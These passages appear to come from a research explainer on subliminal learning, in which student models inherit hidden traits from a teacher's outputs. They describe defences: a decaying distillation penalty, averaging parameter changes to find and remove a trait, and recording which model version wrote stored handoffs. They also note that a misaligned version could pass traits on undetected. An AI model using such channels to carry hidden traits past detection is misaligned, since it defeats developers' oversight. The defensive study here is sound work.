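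Yanagisawa's method, liminal training, penalises the student for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty is constant for the first pass through the data and then falls gradually to zero. When the training data was worked solutions to maths problems, the student gained 22.2 points in maths, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Kitkana and Arora found the method much less effective in their digit network, where it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The penalty weakened the pull towards the teacher early on, but the student kept acquiring the skill as the penalty declined.

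Unlike most defences, Egan's does not require developers to know which trait they are looking for. It trains copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, and compares how the parameters change. The skills vary from task to task, but the trait should appear in every change to about the same degree. Averaging the changes and discounting whatever varies most gives an estimate of the trait's direction. The researchers could then remove it, or exaggerate it until the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

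This method needs several kinds of output from the same module and may miss a trait that appears only in rare circumstances. Egan and colleagues tested the method on one model, with teachers that had the same system prompt in every task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one trained model. It identified the trait from the parameters of nearly every student tested.

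For stored handoffs, the simplest precaution may be to record which version of which model wrote each message. Developers could then exclude a version's messages if they later found that version misaligned. They could also train its replacement from a different base model. The records would help only if somebody detected the misalignment, and they probably could not detect it from the stored numbers.
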